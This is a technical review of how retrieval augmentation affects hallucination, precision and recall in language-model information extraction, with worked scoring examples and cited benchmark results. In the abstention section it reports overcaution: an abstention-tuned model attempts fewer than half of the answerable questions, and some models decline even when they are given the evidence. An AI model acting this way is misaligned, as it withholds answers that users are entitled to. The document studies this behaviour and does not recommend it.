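# Retrieval augmentation in language-model information extraction: effects on hallucination, stability, precision and recall

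## Extraction, retrieval and how errors are counted

Information extraction turns free text into structured items, such as the drugs in a doctor's note, the diagnosis codes for a hospital stay, or the coating properties in a set of engineering papers. Early systems relied on hand-written rules and dictionaries. Later ones used models trained on labelled texts, usually one per task. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, can attempt the same work from only a written description of the task. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this history for hospital records and lists invented facts among the remaining problems.

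LLMs introduce a new kind of error, invention. An LLM writes its answer piece by piece instead of picking it from a fixed list, as a traditional classifier does, so it can produce a drug that the clinical note never mentions or a medical code that does not exist. It can also start or end a name at the wrong word (a boundary error), or give different answers to the same text across repeated runs or when the examples in the prompt, their order or the software changes (instability).

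Retrieval augmentation is one proposed remedy. A program searches a store of text for material related to the input and adds what it finds to the prompt. Any claim that this reduces errors depends on the scoring rule, and changing the rule can double the score of the same output.

### Four extraction tasks

Take the sentence "The patient developed acute renal failure after cisplatin and gentamicin". Cisplatin is a cancer drug and gentamicin an antibiotic, and both can damage the kidneys. Four tasks apply to it:

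- Entity recognition finds the words that name something and gives them a type: "cisplatin" is a drug.
- Relation extraction links two entities: cisplatin, given before, acute renal failure.
- Code mapping, also called entity linking, assigns an identifier from a standard list: "acute renal failure" becomes N17.9 in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.
- Schema filling puts values into a fixed set of fields: first drug, cisplatin; second drug, gentamicin; dose, blank.

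Real schemas often require more than names. For *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two construction-safety experts annotated 530 accident reports from the US workplace safety agency. In one report, loose tools struck a worker who was riding in the back of a van. In the gold annotation, the human-made answer used to score output, the field for protective equipment contains "van was not equipped with rear seats and safety belts". There are many more ways to choose the wrong start or end for a clause like that than for a drug name.

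Papers often use one name for these different tasks, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) distinguish between locating a mention, choosing the standard term and supplying its code. They cite earlier work in which LLMs recognized a concept but gave the wrong identifier. Their own experiment skipped all three steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read 100 neurology notes and marked each of 17 kinds of symptom as present or absent. This task could not produce boundary or coding errors, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can code accurately.

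### The retrieval pipeline

*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the general method and describes it for question answering. Adapted to extraction, the method works as follows.

1. Build the store. A program cuts long documents into chunks, or keeps each short record (a definition, a code, a labelled text) as one item, and indexes them.
2. Search it. Word-match methods such as BM25 score an item by the words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. Embedding methods use a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as the similarity score.
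3. Keep the top *k* items. Some systems fetch a hundred or more candidates by word match and then use embeddings to pick the best few.
4. Write the prompt, which holds the instructions, the *k* items and the input text.
5. Generate the output, usually in a fixed format such as JSON that a database can read.
6. Check it. Chen and colleagues describe programs that test the format, the required fields and the range of each value, and that send failures to a human reviewer. They also want each value to come with the passage that supports it, so that the reviewer can look.

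The search can also come after the LLM has done some of the work. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, use SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary in which every concept has a numeric identifier. In their pipeline, the LLM first lists the phrases that need codes. The program then turns each phrase into a vector of 512 numbers and fetches the five concepts whose names have the closest vectors, and the LLM selects one of them. If the LLM misses a phrase in the first step, the program never searches for it, and the LLM cannot select a correct code that the search failed to fetch. In the pipeline of Nguyen and colleagues, the LLM predicts the type of accident and the program fetches examples of that type first, so a wrong prediction brings in the wrong examples.

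Retrieval coverage is the share of gold items whose evidence or correct code is among the *k* retrieved items. Search researchers usually call this recall, but a separate name avoids confusion with extraction recall. Increasing *k* can raise coverage but never lower it, and it also brings in more irrelevant text.

### What the search can bring back

An annotated example is a training text together with its correct output. It shows how annotators applied the labels, such as whether they included the word "for" in a duration, which the input text alone cannot show. A model that sees a similar labelled sentence can copy its boundaries. However, when annotators were inconsistent, an example shows only one of their conventions. In the data behind *Med7* (2020), a system that extracts medication details, annotators marked both "for 3 weeks" and "3 weeks" as durations.

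A reference entry is a definition, an annotation rule or a record from a code list. It can give the model the meaning of a label, the mentions to leave out, or the codes that exist in the current release. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to condense a 47-page annotation guideline into 2,128 characters. They included the same summary in every prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to accept or reject a candidate concept, so this was not strictly retrieval. Retrieval becomes useful when there are too many rules or codes to include in every prompt, as with the hundreds of thousands of concepts in SNOMED CT.

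Source passages come from the document or record that the model is extracting from, so they add no facts that the document lacks and only change which parts of it the model reads. If a patient record is too long for one prompt, the model may see the relevant page only if the search retrieves it. If the whole record would fit, the search can only remove text, in the hope that a shorter prompt will contain fewer distractions. Wang and colleagues note that some models now accept more than a million tokens (word pieces) at once, so whole records fit more often.

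### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring starts by matching output items to gold items. A match is a true positive (TP), an output item without a match is a false positive (FP), and a gold item without a match is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of output items that are correct, recall is the share of gold items that the system output, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

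$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose the gold annotation for the kidney sentence has three entities, "acute renal failure", "cisplatin" and "gentamicin", and a model outputs "renal failure", "cisplatin" and "nephrotoxicity" (drug damage to the kidneys). Strict matching requires exactly the same words and the same type, while overlap matching requires the same type and at least one shared word.

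| Gold entity | Model output | Strict matching | Overlap matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| acute renal failure | renal failure | 1 FP and 1 FN | 1 TP |
| cisplatin | cisplatin | 1 TP | 1 TP |
| gentamicin | none | 1 FN | 1 FN |
| none | nephrotoxicity | 1 FP | 1 FP |

Strict matching gives one true positive, two false positives and two false negatives, so precision and recall are both 1/3. Under overlap matching, both are 2/3. The difference is due entirely to the missing word "acute", which strict matching counts as two errors: a false positive because "renal failure" is not in the gold list, and a false negative because "acute renal failure" is not in the output.

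Because of this double count, a system tuned for F1 gains by leaving out an entity when it is unsure of the boundary, although most users would rather have the near miss. If the model had left out "renal failure", its strict precision would be 1/2, its recall would still be 1/3, and its F1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.40. Manning (2006) described this problem in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, a widely cited blog post. In Manning's data, from a standard set of news articles, 649 of 887 errors by an entity recognizer involved a wrong label, a wrong boundary or both, and each of these was penalized at least twice.

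Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, proposes counting such an error as half a false positive and half a false negative. In the kidney example, the near miss and the omission then both have an F1 of 0.40. This change alone raised F1 from 85.05 to 88.80 on the output of a German entity recognizer.

Several scoring methods fall between strict and overlap matching, and papers do not always make clear which one they used. *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a 2013 shared task on drug names that reported four scores: exact words and type, exact words with any type, overlapping words with any type, and overlapping words with the right type. Nguyen and colleagues use an exact match, a "soft" match that requires a character similarity of at least 0.8, and a keyword match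 that requires all the essential words. "Renal failure" against "acute renal failure" has a similarity of 0.81 and just passes the soft test. It would fail the keyword test if "acute" were listed as essential, which a kidney specialist would probably want. On their accident data, the same output from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, with 30 examples in the prompt, scored an average F1 of 48.0% by exact match, 60.1% by soft match and 76.3% by keyword match.

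### Four things that papers call hallucination

In the simplest sense, a hallucination is text that is not in the source. Nguyen and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it matches no stretch of the report, even after the program ignores capitals and normalizes the text. "Nephrotoxicity" counts as a hallucination under this test, and so would "kidney failure", although it is a harmless rewording. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source does not support but which may still be true. "Chronic renal failure" would be intrinsic. "Nephrotoxicity" is extrinsic because the sentence gives only the order of events, not their cause, though a doctor might well agree with it.

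In code mapping, "hallucination" usually means a code that does not exist. Born and colleagues distinguish this from a valid code for the wrong concept. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on hospital discharge summaries. Without retrieval, between 10.89% and 19.34% of the codes that the models output were absent from the current US release of SNOMED CT. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from phrases that the researchers supplied, invented codes made up 19.34% of all codes but 52.50% of distinct codes, because an invented code recurs less often, on average, than a real one. Most of the invented codes had a wrong check digit, the final digit that guards against typing errors, so a simple program could catch them. Others are harder to classify, because GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a code from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests, and some of those codes had exactly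 the right meaning.

A third kind of error is a value for a field that the source text doesn't give. The kidney sentence gives no dose, so a model that enters "75 mg" has made it up. An invented dose in the right format could raise some quality scores, such as the field completeness rate that Chen and colleagues recommend, which is the share of required fields with a valid, non-empty value. Born and colleagues tested whether models invent codes mainly for phrases that have no correct code. For each model and setting, they took the 100 phrases that drew the most invented codes. Where the models had chosen the phrases themselves, between 50% and 81% of these phrases also appeared in the gold annotation with a real code, so the lack of a correct code can explain only part of the invention. This result calls for some caution because the gold annotation came partly from the researchers' own commercial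 software.

Finally, some papers count any false positive as a hallucination, including a real mention that the guidelines exclude. If the guidelines covered only cancer drugs, "gentamicin" would be a false positive even though it appears in the sentence. Such errors can be far more common than invented text. When Qwen3.5-27B extracted all the causes of an accident together, 49.6% of its errors were text that was in the report but matched no gold item, and 2.4% were text that was not in the report. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the shares were 38.8% and 28.8%. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which extracts experiments from papers on a metal-coating process, likewise attributes many of its false positives to the model failing to follow instructions rather than inventing values.

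Only the first three kinds count as hallucinated items below, meaning output that the source text does not support or a code that does not exist.

### Why precision measures hallucination only roughly

All of these errors, along with boundary errors, count equally as false positives in the precision score. In the kidney example, strict precision is 1/3, but only one of the two false positives is an invention.

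Gold annotations also omit valid items. In an exploratory review, Hier and colleagues examined the 83 symptom labels that GPT-5.2 had assigned but their reference set lacked. They judged 45 of them likely valid, so more than half of these apparent false positives were probably human oversights. They suggest fatigue as a cause, since annotators had to keep 17 categories in mind through every long note. They found no clear hallucinations among the remaining labels, though these included symptoms that the model had inferred from a prescription and symptoms that the note described as resolved, which a stricter reader would call unsupported. In *Cross- & multi-lingual medication detection*, the "errors" of one system included "Rivotril" and "paroxétine", both real medicines that the annotators of a French dataset had left unmarked.

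Annotation scope can cause a far wider gap. *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a small detector that uses an LLM's internal signals to mark anything that looks like an entity, whatever its type. Its precision against 13 gold datasets was 23.2%. The estimate rose to about 90% when another LLM, whose verdicts the researchers checked against human ones, judged whether each marked phrase was an entity at all. Most of the supposed errors were entities of kinds that the datasets did not cover.

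Scoring programs can also inflate precision by silently discarding output they cannot interpret, such as a relation type that is not on the list, so that inventions are not counted as errors. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026), a study of relation extraction, counts all such output as false positives and shows that adding 20 junk relations to an otherwise perfect answer lowers precision from 1.0 to 0.44.

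*SynNER*, a paper on biomedical entity recognition, reports many questionable gold labels but argues that they do not affect comparisons between systems, because every system is scored against the same labels. That holds if no system has more information than the others about the annotators' habits. Retrieved examples from the same dataset provide such information and can teach a model to leave out the valid items that the annotators left out. Precision then rises even though the model invents just as much as before.

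## Why retrieval should help, and when it should hurt

For each token of its answer, an LLM gives every candidate a probability that depends on the whole prompt, then picks one. Retrieval changes the prompt but not the model, so it can help only by moving probability towards the right tokens, and it can hurt by moving probability away from them.

### How retrieved text shifts the output

Theorists often describe this shift as inference about a hidden task. A prompt fits several readings of what the user wants, and the model's output is an average over those readings, weighted by how well each one fits. With $x$ for the input so far, $R$ for the retrieved text, $y$ for the next token and $z$ for a reading:

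$$p(y \mid x, R) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, R, z)\; p(z \mid x, R)$$

Suppose the model gives equal weight to two conventions for marking durations, "for 3 weeks" and "3 weeks". The search then returns an annotated example that is four times as likely under the first convention. The odds in favor of that convention move from 1:1 to 4:1, or from 50% to 80%. A second such example moves them to 16:1, or 94%, and a third to 64:1, or 98%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the first few examples should have the most effect. If the annotators are as inconsistent as those behind Med7, the odds could stay near 1:1 however many examples the search returns.

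Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the same kind of average to weigh benefit against harm. They single out $z^*$, the reading that the retrieved passages share, and derive how much weight it takes from the readings that the model learned in training. The result depends on a difference between two KL divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution lies from another:

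$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid z)\big)}_{\text{benefit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid z^*)\big)}_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $r$ is a passage, $p_R$ is the distribution of the retrieved text and $p$ is the model's own distribution. The benefit is large when the passages differ from what the model would write without them. The harm is large when the model assigns the passages low probability even under the reading they suggest, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the passages conflict with the model's training. From this they derive a test that needs no labelled data. Benefit outweighs harm at a token if the output with retrieval is closer to the distribution of the retrieved text than to the output without retrieval.

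The derivation assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each), that every token has some minimum probability, and that separators clearly divide the passages. Several steps are approximations. Question-answering experiments with OPT, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, all now old models, supported the theory. The "benefit" term measures how new the retrieved text is to the model, but new text helps only if it is correct.

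Models are often poor at telling true retrieved text from false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered questions from passages with a planted wrong entity. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted entity and only 4.3% gave the right answer from memory. With the correct passage, the same models had answered 53.3% to 72.8% of the questions correctly. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models similarly relied heavily on retrieved text whether it was true or false. The equivalent error in extraction would be copying a drug name from a retrieved example into another patient's record. Models are probably less prone to this error, because the right answer is also in the prompt.

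This suggests that retrieval helps when the text lacks information the model needs. The sentence about acute renal failure does not contain the code N17.9, and a model that has not memorized the code list can only guess at it. The sentence also does not show whether a particular hospital counts a suspected diagnosis. A reference entry or an annotated example can supply either. The word "cisplatin", by contrast, is in the sentence, and a capable model already assigns nearly all of the probability to "drug", so retrieval can add almost nothing and can still distract the model. Wang and colleagues argue for searching only when the model is uncertain, and cite a question-answering experiment in which doing so cut API calls by about 40% with no loss of accuracy.

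### The recall ceiling

Source passages and code lists can fail in a simpler way, when the search does not return what the model needs. Let $G$ be the number of gold items and $C$ the number that the search covers, so that $C/G$ is retrieval coverage. If the model can get only covered items right, then

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{G} = \frac{C}{G} \times \frac{TP}{C} = \text{retrieval coverage} \times \text{extracted share}$$

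The extracted share is the fraction of covered items that the model outputs correctly. It cannot exceed 1, so recall cannot exceed coverage. With a coverage of 0.80, a perfect model would still miss a fifth of the gold items. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) divides retrieval in general the same way, into "exposure" (what the ranking passes to the model) and "utilization" (how the model uses it). It also describes scattered evidence, where the search returns only some of the documents that an answer needs. A relation between a drug on page 2 and a reaction on page 40 counts as covered only if the search returns both pages.

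Each step added to a pipeline adds a factor to the recall calculation. In the SNOMED CT pipeline of Born and colleagues, recall is the share of phrases found, multiplied by coverage and by the share of correct selections. If each of these three steps succeeds 90% of the time, recall is 0.73.

The ceiling on recall is strict only if the model can't get the answer any other way. A model may remember a common code that the search missed, or guess a yes/no field correctly. Recall then rises by the share of items the search missed times the model's success rate on those items. A program that rejects every code outside the retrieved list removes this gain, along with any invented codes. Annotated examples impose no such ceiling, because the model still reads the whole input text.

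### An invented example with 20 gold items

In this example, a system extracts information from a long patient record with 20 gold items after retrieving *k* passages. All the inputs below are invented. The counts are averages over many such records, so they may not be whole numbers.

| *k* | Coverage | Extracted share | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
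| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 15.7 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to five adds about seven correct items and one false positive. Increasing it from five to 20 adds evidence for another 1.6 items, but the model misses more of the items it has evidence for, so correct items fall by about one while false positives quadruple. Precision falls throughout, and recall and F1 peak at *k* = 5.

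Three assumptions produce this peak. Coverage is nearly complete at *k* = 5, the extracted share falls as the prompt grows, and the extra passages bring false positives, such as drugs from an old medication list. Changing the assumptions at *k* = 20 shows how much each contributes:

| Assumption at *k* = 20 | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Extracted share stays at 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
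| False positives stay at 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Both stay at their *k* = 5 values | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Either kind of damage alone is enough to keep F1 below the 0.87 reached at *k* = 5. If the model is as accurate on long prompts as on short ones and ignores irrelevant passages, the peak disappears and more retrieval is better, apart from the cost. The peak also disappears from this range if the search is poor. If coverage were only 0.60 at *k* = 5, F1 there would be 0.68, and retrieving 20 passages would be better.

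If a model doing code mapping must give exactly one code for each of 20 phrases, every miss is also a false positive, so precision, recall and F1 all equal coverage times the extracted share. The same inputs then give scores of 0.48, 0.83 and 0.78. The peak remains but is much flatter, because extra candidates cannot increase the number of codes in the output.

### Retrieved items as noisy examples

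*Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions formally, in a far simpler setting. It studies a model that predicts a number from $d$ input values. The true answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, with unknown weights $\beta$, plus noise. The prompt contains $m$ ordinary examples and $k$ retrieved ones. The retrieved examples have inputs near the query, but their answers may be noisier. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism LLMs use to combine the parts of a prompt.

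If all retrieved examples are equally noisy, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most, up to constant factors,

$$\underbrace{\frac{dm}{(m+k)^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{d^2k}{(m+k)^2}\,\sigma_r^2}_{\text{variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert\beta\rVert^2\left[\frac{d}{m} + d^2\left(\frac{k}{m+k}\right)^2\right]}_{\text{bias}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the noise levels of ordinary and retrieved examples. As *k* grows, the variance shrinks towards zero, because the noise averages out. The last term rises towards a fixed level, because retrieved examples cluster around the query while the model's weights suit examples spread evenly over the input space. The error therefore levels off instead of vanishing. The best *k* is finite and hardly depends on $m$.

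Retrieving more examples works less well if the lower-ranked ones are both farther from the query and noisier. When distance and noise both grow as a power of the rank, the bound on the bias grows without limit, so past some *k* each further example does harm.

Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, trace this divergence to the way the model combines the examples. They compare two methods under the same rank-dependent noise. The bare attention formula averages all the retrieved examples with equal weight, and its error diverges even when every example comes from the right task. Ordinary least squares corrects for how the inputs are spread, and the variance of its predictions keeps falling in proportion to $d/k$. In simulations, weighting the examples by their reliability also stabilized the attention formula.

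Lad and Hao's attention layer is untrained, and they leave open whether a trained one would learn such weights. Their setup also favors least squares, because distant examples, though noisier, are more widely spread and so more informative for fitting a line. An irrelevant clinical note has no comparable benefit to offset its noise.

Other theorems show how retrieval can help. According to *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024), retrieving examples whose cosine similarity to the query is at least $\alpha$ acts like multiplying the number of examples by $\alpha^2 d + 1$, where $d$ is the number of input values. With 100 input values and a similarity of 0.5, one retrieved example is worth about 26 random ones. Kang et al. (2024), in *C-RAG*, prove that retrieval lowers a certified bound on an LLM's error if the retriever and the model are both of "non-trivial" quality.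 Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*, treat the retriever and the predictor as separate components in their error bounds, much as the recall formula separates coverage from extraction.

Guo and colleagues also tested the models ATLAS and RAVEN on two sets of trivia-style questions. When they retrieved solved questions from the training data, accuracy rose steeply until around 20 examples on one dataset and 10 on the other, then fell. When they retrieved Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose slowly and was still rising at 40. They suggest that the training data soon run out of relevant examples, whereas Wikipedia has many more relevant passages. An extraction project with a few hundred labelled texts would run out of relevant examples even sooner.

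The value of *k* for an extraction task cannot be chosen from these results, because the theorems concern the squared error of a single number, while extraction scores depend on a whole set of items, their boundaries and their types. The conditions for a peak plausibly carry over: a small store, a steep fall in relevance with rank, and a model that does not discount poor matches. The height and position of the peak have to be measured by varying *k*.

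### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

When the search misses the evidence for an item, the model may still include the item, contrary to what the invented example assumed. The reason for doubt comes from work on question answering. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible, definite answer to the question from it. An LLM judge applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled cases. When the context was insufficient, the models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. They were also right in 35% to 62% of such cases, through lucky guesses, memory or partial clues, so the strict recall ceiling would not hold for them.

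Joren and colleagues also reported that models abstained less with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 52% of questions, down from 84.1% without retrieval, and Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 18.6%, down from 100%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the figures include questions that retrieval had made answerable.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) looked at unanswerable questions alone and found the opposite. They wrote 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after the retrieval store's cut-off date, and checked for signs that the models had learned the answers in training. Across 27 models, some with two reasoning settings, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with five retrieved passages. This is better evidence about unanswerable questions specifically, and it covers much newer models. Even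 with retrieval, the models on average responded to more than 40% of the questions by inventing an answer or claiming without basis that the feature does not exist. Neither larger nor newer models did reliably better.

More retrieval undid part of the gain. When the models could run up to two further rounds, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered abstention. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, initially abstained for lack of information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more retrieval it answered from a passage about the Magma Cube. A code mapper makes the same mistake when it lacks the right code and picks the nearest one.

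Giving the model an option to abstain does not solve the problem. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice clinical questions after removing the correct answer and adding an "insufficient information" option. Even the better models chose that option in fewer than 40% of cases. The task resembles choosing from a retrieved code list that ends with "none of these".

A search failure may therefore lower precision as well as recall in extraction. At *k* = 1 in the invented example, ten of the 20 items had no evidence in the prompt. If the model gave wrong values for four of those items, precision would drop from 0.95 to 0.68 and F1 from 0.63 to 0.56. A small *k* would no longer be the safe choice for someone who cares mostly about precision.

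Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B, which was tuned to abstain, had a correct abstention rate of 89.3%, against 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that some models declined to answer when they had been given the evidence. In extraction, this leaves fields blank even though their values are in the passage, which lowers recall. Joren and colleagues used a separate filter that combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the system still answered, the filter raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

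These findings should transfer best to schema filling and code mapping, where each field or phrase is like a question the model is expected to answer. Open-ended entity recognition puts less pressure on the model to produce an answer, because it can return an empty list for a sentence that mentions no drugs.

### Material in the middle of long prompts

The extracted share can fall as *k* grows partly because models use some parts of a long prompt better than others. The best-known finding, "lost in the middle", is that accuracy is highest when the relevant text is near the start or end of the prompt. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) attributes this finding to 2023 experiments on answering questions from several documents and looking up values by key.

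Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows mathematically that the bias towards the start and end of the input exists before any training. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the first tokens feed into everything that follows. Residual connections, which pass each token's signal directly from layer to layer, favour the last token. Text in the middle has neither advantage, and its influence shrinks rapidly as layers are added. Chowdhury does not rule out that training could overcome this bias, and its strength varies widely between trained models.

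The evidence closest to extraction comes from *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), in which models pulled answers from long JSON records such as lists of flights. At about 80,000 tokens, moving the relevant record changed performance by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral-large, and models did better when the record came later.

Such tests vary the position of one relevant record, but real searches also return distracting passages. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that for over 60% of questions, at least one of the top ten passages was highly distracting. A favourable position increases the influence of a distracting passage as much as that of a relevant one, so position had little net effect, and arranging passages to suit the model's bias worked no better than shuffling them.

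Reordering passages is even less useful in extraction. A question usually needs one or a few passages, which could go at the end of the prompt. In extraction, 20 gold items may be spread over 15 passages, and some of those must sit in the middle. Splitting the passages over several prompts avoids this, but it requires more calls and creates more chances for false positives.

Models can similarly neglect candidates that appear late in a long list. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models chose which steels to test next. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the whole pool at once, it picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions, but the bias was much weaker when candidates came in small batches. This bias may do little harm when codes are sorted by similarity to the phrase, since the right code is usually near the top, but it could make much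 of an alphabetical list useless.

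## Experiments that add similar annotated examples

Retrieving annotated examples similar to the input only makes sense if they show the annotators' conventions better than other labelled examples do. Many experiments don't test this, because they compare a prompt with retrieved examples only to a prompt with no examples.

### What a random-example control shows

Any labelled examples, even poorly matched ones, teach a model the output format, the kinds of phrase to mark and roughly how many items to expect. A comparison with an example-free prompt credits the search with all of this. A random-example control puts the same number of examples in the prompt but draws them blindly from the same training set. The total gain then splits into two parts:

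$$F1_{\text{similar}} - F1_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{\left(F1_{\text{random}} - F1_{\text{none}}\right)}_{\text{gain from having examples}} + \underbrace{\left(F1_{\text{similar}} - F1_{\text{random}}\right)}_{\text{gain from similarity}}$$

If the gain from similarity is close to zero, a project can write one fixed prompt and do without the search.

The most complete experiment of this kind comes from Ge, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition*. They used five datasets:

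- BC5CDR: research abstracts, with labels for chemicals and diseases.
- NCBI Disease: research abstracts, with four kinds of disease mention.
- MIMIC III: intensive-care notes, with 12 labels ranging from drugs to dates.
- Med-Mentions: research abstracts, with a single label for any concept in the UMLS, a US collection of medical vocabularies.
- Reddit-Impacts: posts from 14 opioid forums, with labels for the clinical and social effects of drug use.

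The table shows GPT-4's F1 as the prompt grows. The basic prompt defines the task and its labels, and uses one labelled sentence to show the format. The full prompt adds a description of the dataset, frequent words for each label, advice on common errors and a paragraph about the UMLS. TF-IDF, like BM25, searches by matching words.

| Dataset | Basic prompt | Basic prompt, 5 random examples | Full prompt, 5 random examples | Full prompt, 5 similar examples (TF-IDF) |
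|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.43 | 76.65 | 78.03 | 85.88 |
| NCBI Disease | 33.56 | 44.24 | 46.93 | 60.08 |
| MIMIC III | 56.63 | 62.94 | 63.58 | 76.24 |
| Med-Mentions | 13.83 | 33.20 | 37.49 | 37.96 |
| Reddit-Impacts | 20.16 | 25.95 | 27.60 | 28.47 |

On Med-Mentions, F1 rises by 24 points from the first column to the last, but choosing similar examples instead of random ones accounts for just half a point of that gain. A study without the random control could have attributed the whole gain to retrieval. Similarity accounts for about half of the total gain on BC5CDR and NCBI Disease, and about two-thirds on MIMIC III.

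### Similar against random examples on five datasets

Ge and colleagues ran the full comparison with GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3-70B, both now several generations old. Each prompt contained 5, 10 or 20 examples. They retrieved the similar examples with four search methods: TF-IDF, SBERT (which compares one vector per sentence), ColBERT (which compares vectors word by word) and DPR (which encodes the query and the stored texts with separate networks). The scores for random examples are averages over four draws, which is sensible because scores with 20 examples on NCBI Disease ranged from 45.1 to 56.5 across draws.

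The search covered each dataset's whole training set, which for Med-Mentions has about 848,000 tokens. "Few-shot" in the title therefore refers to the number of examples in the prompt, not the amount of labelled data. A team with only a few dozen labelled texts is unlikely to find matches this close.

The table below shows GPT-4's scores with 20 examples. The last column is the number of output items per 100 gold items, which equals 100 × recall / precision.

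| Dataset | Random: precision / recall | TF-IDF: precision / recall | F1 | Output per 100 gold items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 74.57 / 89.18 | 85.41 / 88.98 | 81.15 → 87.16 | 120 → 104 |
| NCBI Disease | 51.68 / 52.29 | 61.80 / 67.13 | 51.98 → 64.36 | 101 → 109 |
| MIMIC III | 70.65 / 71.32 | 75.81 / 79.61 | 70.98 → 77.66 | 101 → 105 |
| Med-Mentions | 28.10 / 60.78 | 28.20 / 77.30 | 38.39 → 41.32 | 216 → 274 |
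| Reddit-Impacts | 27.74 / 58.75 | 27.72 / 62.20 | 37.67 → 38.35 | 212 → 224 |

F1 rose on all five datasets, by 5.7 points on average. The gains on BC5CDR and NCBI Disease are clear, since the 95% confidence intervals for random and similar examples do not overlap. The intervals for MIMIC III and Med-Mentions overlap. On Reddit-Impacts, which has only about 200 entities, they nearly coincide (30.0 to 43.4 against 30.8 to 46.3), so that result is weak evidence either way.

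These results do not show a fall in hallucination as defined earlier. The prompt lists the words in the text, and GPT-4 must return each one with a label. A model that follows this format cannot output a drug that the text never mentions. The false positives are words from the text that GPT-4 labelled wrongly, or labelled when the annotators did not. On BC5CDR, similar examples cut these errors from about 30 to 15 per 100 gold items, a large improvement in following the annotators' conventions.

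### Why precision rises in one dataset and recall in another

On BC5CDR the whole gain came from higher precision, and on Med-Mentions from higher recall. This pattern held across the four search methods and three prompt sizes. GPT-4's precision on BC5CDR rose in all 12 comparisons, while its recall rose in only three. On Med-Mentions, recall rose in all 12, and precision never changed by more than 1.7 points.

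Room for improvement could explain the BC5CDR result but not the Med-Mentions one. On BC5CDR, GPT-4 already found 89% of the gold items with random examples, so most of the remaining errors were false positives. On Med-Mentions, precision had far more room to rise than recall (28% against 61%), but it did not change.

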